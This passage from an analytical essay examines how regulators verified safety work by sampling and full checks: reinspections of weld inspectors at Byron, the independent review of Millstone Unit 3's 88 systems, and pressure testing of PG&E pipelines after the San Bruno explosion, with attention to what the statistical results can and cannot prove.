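There is a further problem with the thresholds. With minor exceptions, the reinspectors looked only at items that the original inspector had accepted. They could therefore find faults he had missed, but their agreement rate did not count the faults he had caught. Suppose a share p of the work is faulty and the inspector recognises a fault with probability q. If he never rejects sound work, the faulty share of what he accepts is

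p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose 3% of the work is faulty and the inspector signs for everything without looking, so q is zero. A perfect reinspector would agree with 97% of his decisions, so the inspector would pass the 95% test. If 10% of the work were faulty, an inspector who caught 40% of the faults would fail, because 6.25% of the items he accepted would be faulty. The result depends on the quality of the builders' work as well as the inspector's skill. Separating the two would also require knowing how many faults the inspector caught the first time.

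The opponents came close to making this objection when they complained that a company witness had confused agreement rates with defect detection rates. But they accepted the 90% threshold anyway, so the board did not resolve the point. Forney told the board that inspectors who had missed no significant defects were not necessarily competent, although he called his differences with his NRC colleagues minuscule.

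The programme could expose an incompetent inspector if enough of the work he approved was bad, but only if he was in the sample. Suppose a contractor had 100 inspectors, five of them incompetent. A random draw of 27 would miss all five about 20% of the time, and would miss a single incompetent inspector 73% of the time. Checking a huge number of items does not change this, since thousands of welds passed by one inspector provide little evidence about his colleagues' work.

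The reinspectors could not reach some of the work. They could repeat about 80% of Hatfield's inspections, 70% of Hunter's and well under half of Pittsburgh's, which were mostly of soil and concrete. The company argued that the contractors had trained and certified the inspectors of the inaccessible work in the same way as the others. That is a reasonable argument about competence, but it is not evidence of the condition of any particular buried item. The reinspectors also left out Hatfield's welds if the original inspector could not be identified. These may well have been worse than average, since a missing name suggests carelessness.

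Collusion was harder to rule out, because the contractors used their own staff to repeat the inspections. Pittsburgh brought in people from other sites, and almost all of Hatfield's original inspectors had left, which made favours between colleagues less likely. Outside specialists reviewed every weld the reinspectors rejected, and overturned 1,150 of the 3,136 rejections at Hatfield. This suggests the reinspectors were strict, but the review could not uncover bad welds that the reinspectors had passed.

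Two other checks tested the reinspectors' work. Pittsburgh's recertified inspectors repeated a random selection of the reinspections and mostly got the same results. Kavin Ward, an NRC welding expert, examined about 330 of the three contractors' 31,000 reinspected welds and found no missed deficiency. If he chose them at random and overlooked nothing himself, his result gives 95% confidence that the reinspectors had missed faults in under 1% of the welds.

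### The objections to the sample

The reopened hearing lasted three weeks in July and August 1984. Eugene Ericksen, a sampling statistician, testified for the opponents that the inspectors were not a true random sample, since those with too few inspections had no chance of selection. He said the engineers therefore had to justify each assumption they used in place of random selection, and had not done so. The company's statistician, Martin Frankel, agreed with him on that, but thought people who knew the work could still draw conclusions from it.

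One assumption was that Forney had made the test harder by adding weak inspectors. The opponents pointed out that, among Hunter's weld inspections, the inspectors he chose had a discrepancy rate of 1.5% (9 of 594), against 3.3% (103 of 3,134) for those selected by rule. The board replied that only an absurd quirk of mind could have led Forney to pick the best inspectors while believing them the worst. That doesn't answer the objection, since he could have been wrong about whose work was weak. But his additions only lowered the overall rate from 3.3% to 3.0%. They mattered even less for judging competence, because each inspector had to pass on the basis of his own results.

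Ericksen's other criticisms matter more for judging the quality of the whole plant. He said nobody had shown that the unchecked work was similar to the checked work, and that the analysis ignored clustering, the tendency of one inspector's errors to resemble each other. The board answered that the sample covered a large share of the inspectors, most kinds of work and nearly the whole construction period. That coverage makes a badly unrepresentative sample less likely, but it does not provide an error rate for the unchecked work.

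Dev Kochhar, who studied human performance at the University of Michigan, questioned the choice of the first 90 days because new inspectors may be at their most attentive then and do worse as boredom sets in. The board found this too speculative. Kochhar's own experiments had lasted two or three hours, and he thought the decline would probably start within days, in which case the 90 days would already include it. The board also held, convincingly, that early work was the right test of initial training. However, inspectors can become careless later for reasons other than boredom, such as pressure to finish, and the programme would have missed that unless they had already failed on their early work.

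Kochhar also warned that reinspectors tend to repeat a verdict they already know. The Byron reinspectors knew that the original inspectors had accepted almost every item. The board thought the reinspectors' strictness had offset any such tendency, but it could not see why anyone had given them the original inspectors' names.

The opponents also noted that 16% of the sampled inspectors across all eight contractors had missed a threshold. The board declined to consider the figure because five of the contractors were outside the scope of the hearing and nobody had examined their data there. The favourable results supporting the licence therefore came from three of the eight contractors.

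### What the refusal achieved

On 16 October 1984 the board found the inspectors competent and the work adequate, and authorised the licences. This time the opponents appealed. Fitzgerald (1985), an NRC lawyer, sent the appeal decision to the Commissioners with *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)*. The opponents had argued that the company should have re-examined enough of the most safety-critical work to show that no serious defect remained. On 20 December the Appeal Board replied that the opponents had misread its instructions. The case had arisen from doubts about the inspectors' qualifications, not from any defect they had missed, so proof of their competence was enough. Agreement rates are a weak measure of competence, so the direct evidence from more than 160,000 reinspections is a better reason to accept the result than the presumption the Appeal Board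 relied on.

After the January refusal, the company and NRC staff disclosed that the supposed full reinspection of Systems Control's equipment had covered only a sample. The staff required the company to show that all the equipment was sound. Engineers started with 80 of the hangers that support the cable trays and calculated the strength of the three weakest, which could carry at least twice their design load. They then inspected about 3,000 selected connections. At least one was weaker than the limit they had set, which triggered a check of every accessible connection.

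According to Fitzgerald's copy of the decision, inspectors eventually checked all but 816 of the 31,583 welded connections. They found 83 with part of the weld missing, but none of these defects was significant for the design. A random sample of 58, the size used in the industry's weld plan, would have missed all 83 about 85% of the time.

A fine would have punished Commonwealth Edison for supervising its contractors badly, but would have left the old inspection records just as doubtful. A larger sample would not have solved the problem in January either, because the final results were not yet available and the NRC staff could not say what they would prove. The refusal forced the company to defend its method and its engineers' judgements under cross-examination. The company also began to use the reinspection data as evidence about the quality of the work, which it had not planned to do.

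Without the hearing, NRC staff would have settled much of this out of public view. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1983), the staff had earlier asked to explain matters related to its open investigations of Hatfield to the judges alone.

The refusal did not cause the reinspection, which was already under way. The staff had also said that they would not let the plant operate until they were satisfied with the results. The Appeal Board thought the judges could have kept the hearing open until the results arrived. The judges could then have tested the same evidence in the same way, provided the company still had no licence while it waited.

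## Millstone, 1996 to 1998: the operator checks everything and an outsider checks a sample

At Diablo Canyon and Byron, the NRC was deciding whether new reactors could start. Millstone, a three-reactor station in Connecticut, had been running for years when the NRC found that the plant and its operation did not match its licensing basis. Before Unit 3 could restart, its operator, Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, reviewed all 88 systems it classed as important to safety. An outside firm then tested that review on a sample.

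### A plant that did not match its documents

The operator of an American reactor writes a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and how the operator will run it. This report forms part of the licensing basis. In the autumn of 1995, NRC staff found that Millstone's operator was refuelling Unit 1 and cooling its spent fuel in ways inconsistent with the report. Unit 1 shut down for a planned refuelling that November. In December the NRC told the company that before restarting the reactor it must explain how it would keep the plant within its licence. Taylor, the NRC's executive director, recounted this in *Millstone Restart Review Process* (1997), a plan he wrote for the Commissioners.

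In February 1996 the company's own investigators reported a breakdown in configuration management, the procedures that keep a plant consistent with its documents, and warned that the other two reactors might have the same problem. On 20 February the company shut down Unit 2 because debris could have blocked valves in an emergency cooling system. On 30 March it shut down Unit 3 because some of the valves that seal off the containment did not meet NRC requirements. Soon afterwards it discovered that its stress calculations for the recirculation spray system, which removes heat from the containment after an accident, had not properly allowed for the temperature of the pipes. *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) dates both Unit 3 faults to the reactor's first operation. In that paper Callan, who had succeeded Taylor, recommended letting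 the reactor restart.

Outdated drawings were only part of the problem. Some documents contained errors, some design requirements had never reached the procedures or the hardware, and some modifications were badly engineered. Comparing drawings with equipment will not reveal a stress calculation that has been wrong since construction, so somebody had to check the engineering as well.

The NRC had learned of the problems partly from allegations, and its staff saw a connection between the company's poor record of fixing faults and its treatment of the employees who reported them. On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered the company to draw up a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them from retaliation, and to have an outside firm oversee it. In August 1997, two contractor employees who worked on valves lost their jobs in retaliation. The company reversed the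 dismissals, but the NRC proposed an $88,000 penalty, according to *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2* (Travers, 1999). Retaliation matters for verification because employees often know about faults missing from the records, and a company that punishes them for speaking up will have a shorter list of known faults than it should.

### The order of 14 August 1996

NRC staff told the company on 12 August 1996 that they wanted an independent check of its corrective work. The company committed to this in writing the next day, and the NRC made the commitment binding on 14 August. No Millstone reactor could restart until an NRC-approved contractor had completed an Independent Corrective Action Verification Program to the agency's satisfaction.

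The contractor had to establish whether the company had found and fixed the departures from its licensing basis, whether it had documented that basis and used it in making the repairs, and whether its procedures would keep the plant in compliance with it. The contractor had to send its findings to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate changes to them beforehand. Separately, the NRC had put the station in a category of troubled plants that could restart only after a vote of the Commissioners. The company kept its licences, but in practice it had to prove its case again, much as in re-licensing.

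### The company reviews 88 systems

Under an NRC rule on maintenance, the company had already sorted its systems by importance. At Unit 3, 88 systems were safety-related, significant for risk, or both. The company re-established the licensing and design basis of each of the 88 and separately reviewed certain plant-wide subjects, such as fire protection.

By July 1996 the operator had listed 1,187 discrepancies and judged that it had to deal with 597 of them before restart. It later estimated its total effort at about 700,000 person-hours. The work led to 491 changes to the safety analysis report, 195 to procedures and 138 to drawings, as well as 223 modifications to the plant itself.

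The company's verification was full in that it covered every system on its list, but it did not check every calculation. When its engineers reviewed a calculation, they looked at the inputs, assumptions and methods and asked whether the result was reasonable. They did not normally go through it line by line. The list also needed checking, because NRC inspectors had found several problems in an early version in November 1996. An NRC team later found that the company had not reviewed whether it was following the administrative section of its technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence.

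### Three tiers of independent checking

The independent verifier at Unit 3 was Sargent & Lundy, the firm that had assessed the weld discrepancies at Byron. About 100 of its reviewers spent some 160,000 hours on the work between May 1997 and May 1998.

In the first tier, the outside reviewers took vertical slices through 15 of the 88 systems. They reviewed the original design, every modification since the operating licence, and the procedures for running, testing and maintaining the equipment. They also walked through the plant to check whether it matched the drawings, and followed the connections from these systems into 51 others. The work covered about 1,500 calculations and 2,600 drawings.

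The second tier was broader and shallower. The reviewers began with the accidents analysed in the safety report and identified 22 systems that would have to respond to them. For each system, they used test results and calculations to check the critical characteristics, such as the flow a pump must deliver or the signal that must start it. Four of the 22 overlapped with the first tier.

In the third tier, they examined 11 processes through which the company could alter the plant or its documents without a full design change, such as revising a drawing or resetting an instrument. They reviewed about 300 past changes from every five-year period since licensing and from systems outside the first tier. If these processes had introduced errors, the errors could have been anywhere in the plant, so they used this tier to look for a common cause in systems that nobody was examining in depth.

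NRC inspectors put in about 12,000 hours of their own. They watched Sargent & Lundy at work, repeated parts of its review, and inspected one system that it had not been asked to examine in depth.

Local residents objected that the company had chosen the verifier and would pay it, and that the firm earned much of its income from the nuclear industry. Taylor acknowledged how hard it was to find a competent firm with no previous connection to the company. The NRC interviewed every reviewer and excluded anyone who had a financial interest in the company or had previously done technical work on Unit 3. Sargent & Lundy could not seek other work from the plant's owner until a year after the contract ended. NRC staff also monitored all conversations between the two companies except administrative ones, which made exchanging technical information slow and inefficient.

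Sargent & Lundy posted each finding on a public website two business days after issuing it, and added the company's reply and its own response. Anyone could see what the reviewers had alleged and why they later dropped it. The NRC told the firm to reconsider the severity of some findings and to reinstate others that it had dismissed as editorial errors.

These rules guarded against favouritism, but a verifier can also miss a fault because it trusts the same analysis as the operator. The company had found that the recirculation spray pumps would have had too little pressure at their inlets after an accident, so it fitted a plate to restrict the flow. The plate sat just upstream of a flexible joint, an unusual arrangement. The problem came to light only in testing, when the metal liners inside the joints came loose and pieces washed down the pipes. When the NRC asked Sargent & Lundy why it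 had not foreseen this, the firm replied that it had relied on an analysis by Westinghouse, the company's supplier, and knew that tests were coming. The analysis had assumed a lower flow than the test produced.

### The NRC and the public choose the systems

The company had no say in which 15 systems Sargent & Lundy would examine. The NRC chose the first four: service water, two spray systems that cool the containment, and the tank that supplies them. It used a judgement sample, giving most weight to risk but also considering how complicated a system was, how often the company had modified it, and its past problems.

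Residents worried that the company might learn in advance which systems had been selected and take special care over them. The NRC therefore offered the remaining choice to the Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, which the State of Connecticut had set up. The NRC supplied a list of 24 systems in nine groups, and a subcommittee of the council agreed that all nine groups were reasonable candidates. At a council meeting on 17 July 1997, members of the public drew two groups at random, which together contained 11 systems. One group was the emergency diesel generators and their supporting systems, and the other was ventilation systems that filter the air around the reactor.

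The company had told the NRC that same day that it had finished looking for problems in all 88 systems, so by the time anybody knew the result of the draw, it was too late to search those 11 more carefully than the rest. The draw was an improvement on Byron, where the owner had known the rule for selecting inspectors, and on Diablo Canyon, where the verifiers chose the systems themselves. It also gave people who distrusted both the company and the NRC a part in the selection that neither could control, although the NRC still wrote the list they drew from.

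### What the reviewers found

Sargent & Lundy issued 1,100 preliminary findings. It withdrew many of them after further review, and others were faults the company already knew about. The table shows the number of new findings as of 21 May 1998, when only a few remained open, and how the NRC had said it would respond to findings at each level.

| Level | Meaning | Findings | NRC's stated response |
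|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A system is outside its licensing or design basis and could not do its job | 0 | Probably review at least one more system |
| 2 | The same, but for only one of a system's duplicate halves | 0 | Probably look for similar faults in other systems |
| 3 | A system is outside its basis but could still do its job | 18 | Possibly look elsewhere, if the company's corrections were ineffective |
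| 4 | A minor error, with the system still within its basis | 580 | Expand only if an uncorrected trend cast doubt on the basis |

Travers reported the following year that the final count at level 3 was 22. Of the 18 known in May, eight concerned the ventilation systems that members of the public had drawn for the sample, including errors in calculations and in the requirements for fans.

Many of the level 4 findings were small arithmetic errors, which Sargent & Lundy caught because it read calculations line by line. The total alarmed some people, but Callan answered that none of these errors put the plant outside its licensing basis and that the company's less detailed method had been good enough to catch important errors. That is probably fair for any single arithmetic error. But the reviewers and the NRC both concluded that the company was careless in performing and checking calculations,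 and carelessness can also produce a serious error.

The NRC's own inspectors found a more worrying problem in August and September 1997, when they examined the charging system. The company had already reviewed that system, and Sargent & Lundy was not reviewing it in depth. The inspectors found that air trapped in nearby spray pipes might reach the charging and safety injection pumps and stop them from moving water. The company had missed this. It later satisfied the NRC that the air would not have disabled the pumps, but nobody knew that when the inspectors raised the question.

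In response, six of the company's specialists spent eight weeks looking for similar problems in about 25 systems that would start up after a small leak of reactor coolant. They wrote 14 reports of faulty conditions, and the company had to resolve 12 of them before restart. The full review had missed these problems despite taking hundreds of thousands of hours, and the company found them only because the NRC had inspected one more system.

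By Callan's count, NRC inspectors recorded 28 violations equivalent to level 3 in less than a tenth of the time Sargent & Lundy took to record 18. The comparison is rough, because the inspectors also counted breaches of procedure and looked where they expected problems. Still, it suggests that Sargent & Lundy's total was well short of the actual number.

### Requests for an automatic rule

Members of the public had asked the NRC to fix in advance which findings would automatically enlarge the independent review. The staff refused, saying that detailed design reviews are too complex for automatic thresholds. After criticism from the public and the NRC's inspector general, they defined the four levels of findings. But they did not send the company the responses listed in the table until 30 January 1998, eight months after Sargent & Lundy had started, and they described even the response to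 a level 1 finding as only likely.

This expansion rule was loose, arguably looser than the original plan. In January 1997 Taylor had proposed to call any departure from the licensing basis a "defect", and a defect might lead the NRC to suspend, expand or repeat the verification. All 18 findings at level 3 met that definition. The staff decided against expansion each time because the company had corrected the fault and looked for others like it. They treated the company's extra review of 25 systems as equivalent to an expansion, but that review was part of the company's own checking and did not expand the independent check.

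At Unit 2, which restarted later, another firm's review confirmed 75 level 3 findings, and the NRC again saw no need to expand the review. Travers attributed the higher number partly to an older plant with a less clearly defined licensing basis, and partly to areas where the company was still searching for faults. For one part of the Unit 2 work, the staff adopted an automatic rule. The verifier checked a sample of 30 of the company's corrections, and a single level 3 problem would have enlarged the sample. An automatic rule is easier to apply to similar corrections than to systems that each take months to review, but the NRC could at least have promised to add another system after any level 1 finding.

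Citizens' groups also challenged the restart through formal petitions. The Citizen's Awareness Network used a procedure that lets anyone ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. It complained about a planning document in which the company's managers wrote of the need to "isolate cynics", even though the plant was under orders to protect critics. The NRC staff had not yet replied when Callan recommended restart, and the Commissioners arranged a closed meeting on the matter. Another group, the Citizens Regulatory Commission, asked to intervene over two proposed changes to the licence. The staff answered that the reactor could restart before the NRC ruled on the changes, and that the company had judged that the systems involved were fit for use or soon would be.

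### What fifteen systems can prove

If Sargent & Lundy had drawn its 15 systems at random from the 88, it would have had an 83% chance of missing a single seriously faulty system. Even if it had found no serious fault in the 15, as many as 14 of the 88 could still have been seriously faulty at 95% confidence, because a random draw would have missed all 14 nearly 6% of the time.

The actual selection supports an even weaker conclusion. The public's draw covered only 24 systems, and the NRC had picked four others by judgement, so about 60 had no chance of being drawn. The draw was also small, at two of the nine groups on the list. If three of the nine had contained a serious fault, there would still have been a 42% chance that two groups drawn at random were both free of serious faults.

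Taylor had considered a statistical sample but rejected it because he thought the cost unjustified. He calculated that the contractor would need to review 59 systems to be 95% confident that 95% of all the systems were free of defects. That figure is correct for a very large population but too high for this one. With 88 systems, a random sample of 39 with no defects would have been enough, though that is still more than twice as many in-depth reviews as Sargent & Lundy carried out.

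His better objection was that the systems were too unlike one another to count as equal items. The starter of a diesel generator and the 4,160-volt network that feeds much of the plant are both "systems", but a sample that treats them as interchangeable doesn't mean much. The stratified sampling that the statisticians proposed at Diablo Canyon would have been one way to deal with this.

Taylor nevertheless wanted results that the NRC could reasonably extend to the systems outside the sample. The 15 sampled systems were a reasonable test of the company's review, and the staff could extend their judgement of that review to the other 73 systems. If Sargent & Lundy had found that a safety system the company had passed could not work, the NRC would have had good reason to distrust the company's work on the rest. Because it found none, the NRC could give that work some credit. The NRC's confidence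 in the 73 systems still rested mainly on the company's engineers having reviewed each one, and the sample would have been a poor substitute for that review.

This was also a better test than the agreement rates at Byron, which could reflect either careful inspection or good workmanship. At Millstone the company had reported more than a thousand discrepancies, so there were many to miss, and careless checking would probably have left far more than 18 departures from the licensing basis for Sargent & Lundy to find.

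Callan admitted that it was "reasonable to assume that similar types of findings may exist in other systems". Fourteen of the 18 findings at level 3 belonged to the 15 systems, and the other four were more general. If the remaining 73 systems had faults at the same rate, they would have contained roughly 70 more. The true number may have been lower, since the NRC had deliberately picked some difficult systems. Callan expected any remaining faults to be of low significance, and concluded that there was reasonable assurance that the plant complied with its licensing basis. The evidence supports him quite well on minor faults, but it cannot rule out a few serious ones, and the trapped air had shown that the company's review could miss a problem of that kind.

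### After the restart

The Commissioners authorised the restart on 15 June 1998, and Unit 3 started up on 30 June. By December its performance was acceptable for a reactor that had been idle for over two years, according to *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Travers, 1998). However, the company still had problems planning work, clearing its engineering backlog and controlling the plant's configuration. Configuration control had also failed before.

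By April 1999 the reactor had shut down abruptly from full power four times. Operators stopped it by hand three of those times, twice because salt water had leaked in and once because a storm had fouled the cooling water. A review of design documents would hardly have prevented those three shutdowns. But Travers also reported that work the company had put off until after restart contributed to some of the upsets. The company had not thoroughly engineered several of the last modifications it made before restart, and in one case this damaged equipment.

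In another event, carbon dioxide escaped into a room full of cables and drifted into the control room, where the operators had to put on breathing equipment. The plant's design basis did not include this hazard, so the company and Sargent & Lundy were unlikely to find it when they compared the plant with its licensing and design basis.

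## California gas pipelines after San Bruno: test or replace every pipe without reliable records

At Millstone, reviewers could walk through the plant and compare much of the equipment with its drawings. Gas transmission pipelines lie underground, so an operator depends heavily on its files to know what kind of pipe it has. On 9 September 2010, one of these pipelines burst beneath San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The pipeline belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which also owned Diablo Canyon.

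### The pipe in the files and the pipe in the ground

According to PG&E's drawings, this part of Line 132 was 30-inch seamless steel pipe of a standard grade, installed in about 1956. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the wreckage. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2011), a letter to the company dated 3 January, reported that the burst section consisted of five pieces, some only about four feet long. Contrary to the drawings, the short pieces had lengthwise seams of various types, some welded from one side only. The investigators could not confirm who had made some of these pieces.

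Someone who knew the history of pipe-making could have spotted the error without excavating the pipe. The trade magazine ISHN reported the NTSB's finding that no manufacturer was making such seamless pipe at the time. Yet the entry stayed in PG&E's pipeline database until the explosion.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates PG&E, had audited the company's pipeline safety programme in 2005 and 2010. The audits identified almost none of the problems that the accident investigators later found, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011) of 26 September to the federal pipeline regulator. The auditors made random spot checks of the database and confirmed that PG&E used cautious values where data were missing. This was a reasonable way to check how PG&E handled missing data, but the San Bruno entry had been filled in.

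The NTSB traced the accident to poor quality control in 1956, when PG&E installed a badly welded section with a visible flaw in its seam. The flaw grew over the years, and the pipe burst when electrical work elsewhere on the system raised the pressure.

A pressure test would probably have exposed the flaw. In such a test, workers fill the pipe with water and raise the pressure well above the maximum allowable operating pressure, the highest pressure at which the operator may run the pipe. California began requiring these tests for new pipelines in 1961, and the federal government followed in 1970. In an area like San Bruno, the test pressure had to be 1.5 times that maximum, or 600 pounds per square inch for Line 132.

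Both governments exempted pipelines already in the ground. Under the federal exemption, known as the grandfather clause, an operator could set a pipe's pressure limit at the highest pressure it had experienced between 1965 and 1970. Officials added the clause at the last stage of rule-making, without public comment, after another agency warned that thousands of miles of older pipe could not otherwise keep running at their existing pressures. The NTSB found no safety justification for it. About 180,000 miles of pipeline, more than half the national onshore total, predated the 1970 requirement, and the federal regulator did not track how many miles relied on the clause.

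PG&E also used its faulty database to decide which pipes to inspect and how. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011), issued to the company the same day, criticised PG&E for not requiring the data to be complete and accurate. A false entry could therefore cause the inspection programme to miss a weak pipe.

### Traceable, verifiable and complete

In its January letter, the NTSB urged PG&E to search for every record of its pipelines in populated areas that lacked an earlier pressure test, and then to calculate each pipeline's pressure limit from its weakest component. The records had to be "traceable, verifiable, and complete". On an ordinary reading, an engineer can follow such a record back to its origin, confirm it against other evidence and find nothing important missing. But the NTSB did not define the phrase, and neither did the CPUC when it ordered the company to comply.

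The NTSB preferred records to testing because a test takes the pipeline out of service, and a failed test can keep it out for a long time. If the records proved inadequate, PG&E was to test the pipe with a short spike of pressure, usually 139% of the limit for about half an hour, followed by a standard test. The spike is meant to break flaws that might otherwise survive and grow.

PG&E's first answer, on 15 March 2011, covered 1,805 miles. The company had set the pressure limit for 455 of them under the grandfather clause, and had found records of the old operating pressure for 432. PG&E believed the new standard allowed such records, but they showed only the pressure at which the pipe had once operated and did not establish its physical characteristics. The CPUC's executive director rejected the answer the next day, and the commission soon ordered PG&E to explain why it should not be held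 in contempt.

The company then admitted that it would not find records for every component of its older pipelines. It proposed to fill the gaps with assumptions based on what it had been buying at the time, engineering judgement and some excavation. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group, said that about 700 miles of pipe in populated areas had no pressure-test records. PG&E put the pipe at issue at 705 miles, or 39% of the 1,805, and estimated that testing or replacing it all would take about five years.

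Two other gas companies, both in southern California, took the phrase literally and concluded that pipe more than 50 years old could rarely meet it. They instead looked for evidence of any earlier pressure test, and reported finding it for 1,148 of their 1,622 miles of pipe. These figures and the parties' arguments appear in the background section of the CPUC decision that followed.

The commission's safety staff wanted PG&E to test or replace pipe wherever the company relied on an assumption. San Francisco's city government agreed and thought the standard clearly required an actual record for each component. TURN added that even perfect records would not reveal a defective weld.

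### The order of June 2011

On 9 June 2011 the commission ordered every operator of gas transmission pipelines in California to plan to pressure-test or replace all pipe that had never been tested or whose test records lacked sufficient detail. Operators were to start with populated areas and eventually cover the rest of the state.

The CPUC stressed that the San Bruno data "were not missing; the recorded data were factually inaccurate". A careful engineer who finds a blank will investigate or assume the worst, but has no warning that an entry is wrong. The commission decided that pressure limits calculated from records could help set priorities and temporary pressure reductions, but were not reliable enough for permanent use. This reversed the NTSB's order of preference, which had made testing the fallback.

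PG&E's files contained false entries, which was a good reason to distrust them. The southern companies' main problem was missing records, so false entries were a weaker reason to make them test their pipe. A better reason was that the oldest pipes had never been tested and were also the least likely to have complete records.

An old pressure test still counted if its record contained everything the rules required at the time. A test from before the 1961 rules had to have lasted at least an hour. Engineers also needed to know what components were in the ground before testing, because a test can damage a misidentified pipe. PG&E therefore had to finish its list of pipeline features, using the most cautious assumption wherever the evidence was ambiguous.

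The order made operators responsible for listing their untested segments. San Francisco had asked for a third party to carry out all the tests, but the CPUC did not order this. An incomplete list could leave a pipe untested, just as an incomplete sampling frame can keep an item out of a sample. In May 2014, PG&E (2014) identified about 62 miles of untested pipe in populated or high-consequence areas that the first phase of its programme did not cover.

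### What the tests found, and who paid

PG&E began testing in April 2011. By the end of the year it had completed 97 tests, which revealed weaknesses in three segments, near Bakersfield, Palo Alto and Woodside, according to PG&E (2011). The pipe near Bakersfield tore open in October and blew a crater in an alfalfa field (Insurance Journal, 2011). Two weeks later a test burst the pipe at Woodside, on the same line that had exploded in San Bruno. Mud and rocks spilled onto a motorway, which partly closed for four hours (Van Derbeken, Bulwa and Lee, 2011).

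The CPUC's executive director told reporters that the Woodside pipe had a previously undetected weakness that the company could now fix, according to UPI (2011). The tests used higher pressures than normal service, so the failures show that these pipes lacked the required safety margin, not that they were about to explode. The failure rate of about 3% can't be extended to the rest of the system because PG&E gave priority to pipe resembling the section at San Bruno.

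A pressure test loads every foot of a segment at once, so it should find any flaw that cannot withstand the test pressure, regardless of what is in the pipe's records. In the detection formula, q is close to one for these flaws but close to zero for smaller flaws that survive the test and may grow later. Passing the test also does not establish the grade of the pipe's steel.

In December 2012 the commission approved the first phase of PG&E's programme. The CPUC's draft decision (2012) required PG&E to test 783 miles of pipe, replace 186 miles, and modify 199 miles so that inspection tools could travel through them. It also required 228 automated valves. The whole plan cost $2.2 billion, according to *Both sides unhappy with $2.2 billion PG&E safety plan* (Reisman, 2012).

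By mid-2014 PG&E had tested 566 miles and replaced nearly 88. In a later summary, PG&E counted 847 miles verified by testing or records and 127 miles replaced. It verified some of the pipe through records of earlier tests, accepting 119 miles by the end of 2013 because those records met the new standard. It also finished checking the pressure limits of its whole system, about 6,750 miles, on 1 July 2013, according to a safety staff review by the CPUC (2014).

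PG&E asked to raise $769 million from customers over three years for the work. The draft decision allowed $299 million, or 39%, and made shareholders pay for testing pipe whose test records were missing. The commission also cut the company's return on its investment in the programme to 6.35%, from the 11.35% it had requested. According to Reisman, the average household would pay an extra 88 cents a month in 2013 and $1.36 in 2014. PG&E (2012) objected that the commission was only partly funding work needed to meet the state's new standards.

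The commission's treatment of pipe from 1956 to 1961 shows why it divided the cost this way. A filing in the CPUC's records (2013) reproduces the commission's finding that PG&E had generally tested new pipe in those years, and that customers had already paid for the tests. If PG&E had looked after the records, the programme would not have needed to include this pipe. Charging customers again would have made them pay for the company's record-keeping mistakes.

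Retesting the pipe may still have been worthwhile, because a company's general practice is weak evidence about any particular pipe. The pipe at San Bruno also dated from about 1956, and the NTSB included Line 132 among the lines with no earlier pressure test.

In 2015 the commission ordered shareholders to pay a further $1.6 billion for the unsafe operation of the gas system. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations*, $850 million of this was for pipeline safety improvements.

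### Was it worth testing everything?

PG&E expected the records search and the calculations based on it to cost about $100 million. TURN supported using records to decide which pipes to test first, but said that if the calculations cost tens of millions of dollars, the money would be better spent on tests and repairs. After the commission proposed testing or replacing the pipe anyway, the Greenlining Institute, another advocacy group, asked whether the records work was still worth its cost. The commission answered that tests would take years, and engineers needed the information in the meantime to reduce pressures and choose priorities. This need justifies much of the search, though not necessarily an attempt to document every fitting.

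The southern companies warned of widespread pipe replacement and wanted a gradual transition. In a later brief, SoCalGas argued that the order imposed new requirements rather than correcting past imprudence, because nobody had required it to test pipe or keep test records between 1935 and 1955. That is a strong argument about who should pay, but it has no bearing on whether untested pipe is safe.

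Pressure testing also disrupts supply. PG&E asked to use other inspection methods where a test would cut off customers, and the southern companies wanted to use tools that travel inside the pipe. The NTSB thought highly of these tools but estimated that they had at most a 90% chance of detecting a known type of defect, and many older pipelines had to be modified before the tools could be used. The commission treated them as a supplement to pressure testing.

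Leaving doubtful pipe in service at reduced pressure can also threaten gas supply. In September 2011 PG&E warned that pressure restrictions at its Topock station could force it to cut gas deliveries that winter. It asked the CPUC to lift them after validating the strength of piping that lacked complete test records. The physical check offered a way to restore supply that searching the files further might never have provided.

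### The federal rule allows sampling

In 2019 the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), adopted a different approach. Section 192.624 of its rules requires operators to reconfirm the pressure limits of certain pipelines, including many that relied on the grandfather clause. Operators can do this by pressure testing the pipe, replacing it, lowering its pressure or carrying out an engineering critical assessment, which uses the properties of the steel and the likely defects to calculate what the pipe can withstand.

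Such a calculation requires knowing what the pipe is made of. Section 192.607 sets out how to establish this when records are not traceable, verifiable and complete. Kornuta, Corbin and Veloo note that this is a common problem with older pipe. Operators had to have procedures for the new requirements by 1 July 2020, according to St Germain (2023).

The text of the rule is in the eCFR's *Verification of Pipeline Material Properties and Attributes*, the government's online edition. The procedure works as follows:

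1. The operator groups similar pipe into populations. All the pipe in a population must have the same wall thickness, grade and manufacturing process, with manufacturing and construction dates no more than two years apart.
2. Whenever workers expose some of this pipe for a repair or certain other jobs, they test its properties. If they use a non-destructive method, they take at least ten strength readings at each location.
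3. They continue until they have tested one excavation per mile, or 150 excavations if the population is longer than 150 miles.
4. If a result contradicts the available information or the properties the operator has been assuming, the operator must expand the sample. The expanded programme must give at least 95% confidence that the properties in use are valid, and the operator must notify PHMSA in advance.

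An operator may design its own sampling plan from the start if the plan meets the same 95% confidence level. The default of one excavation per mile has no stated confidence level.

Section 192.607 also sets no limit on the share of bad items, unlike the 95/5 criterion at Watts Bar. If 150 random excavations all matched the file, there would be 95% confidence that the file was wrong for less than 2% of the pipe. Ten matching excavations in a ten-mile population would rule out only error rates above about 26% at the same confidence level.

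In practice, crews dig where something needs attention, so the excavations are not a random sample. Nobody picks the sites to make the records look good, but pipe that never needs a repair may never be sampled, and its records may be better or worse than the rest.

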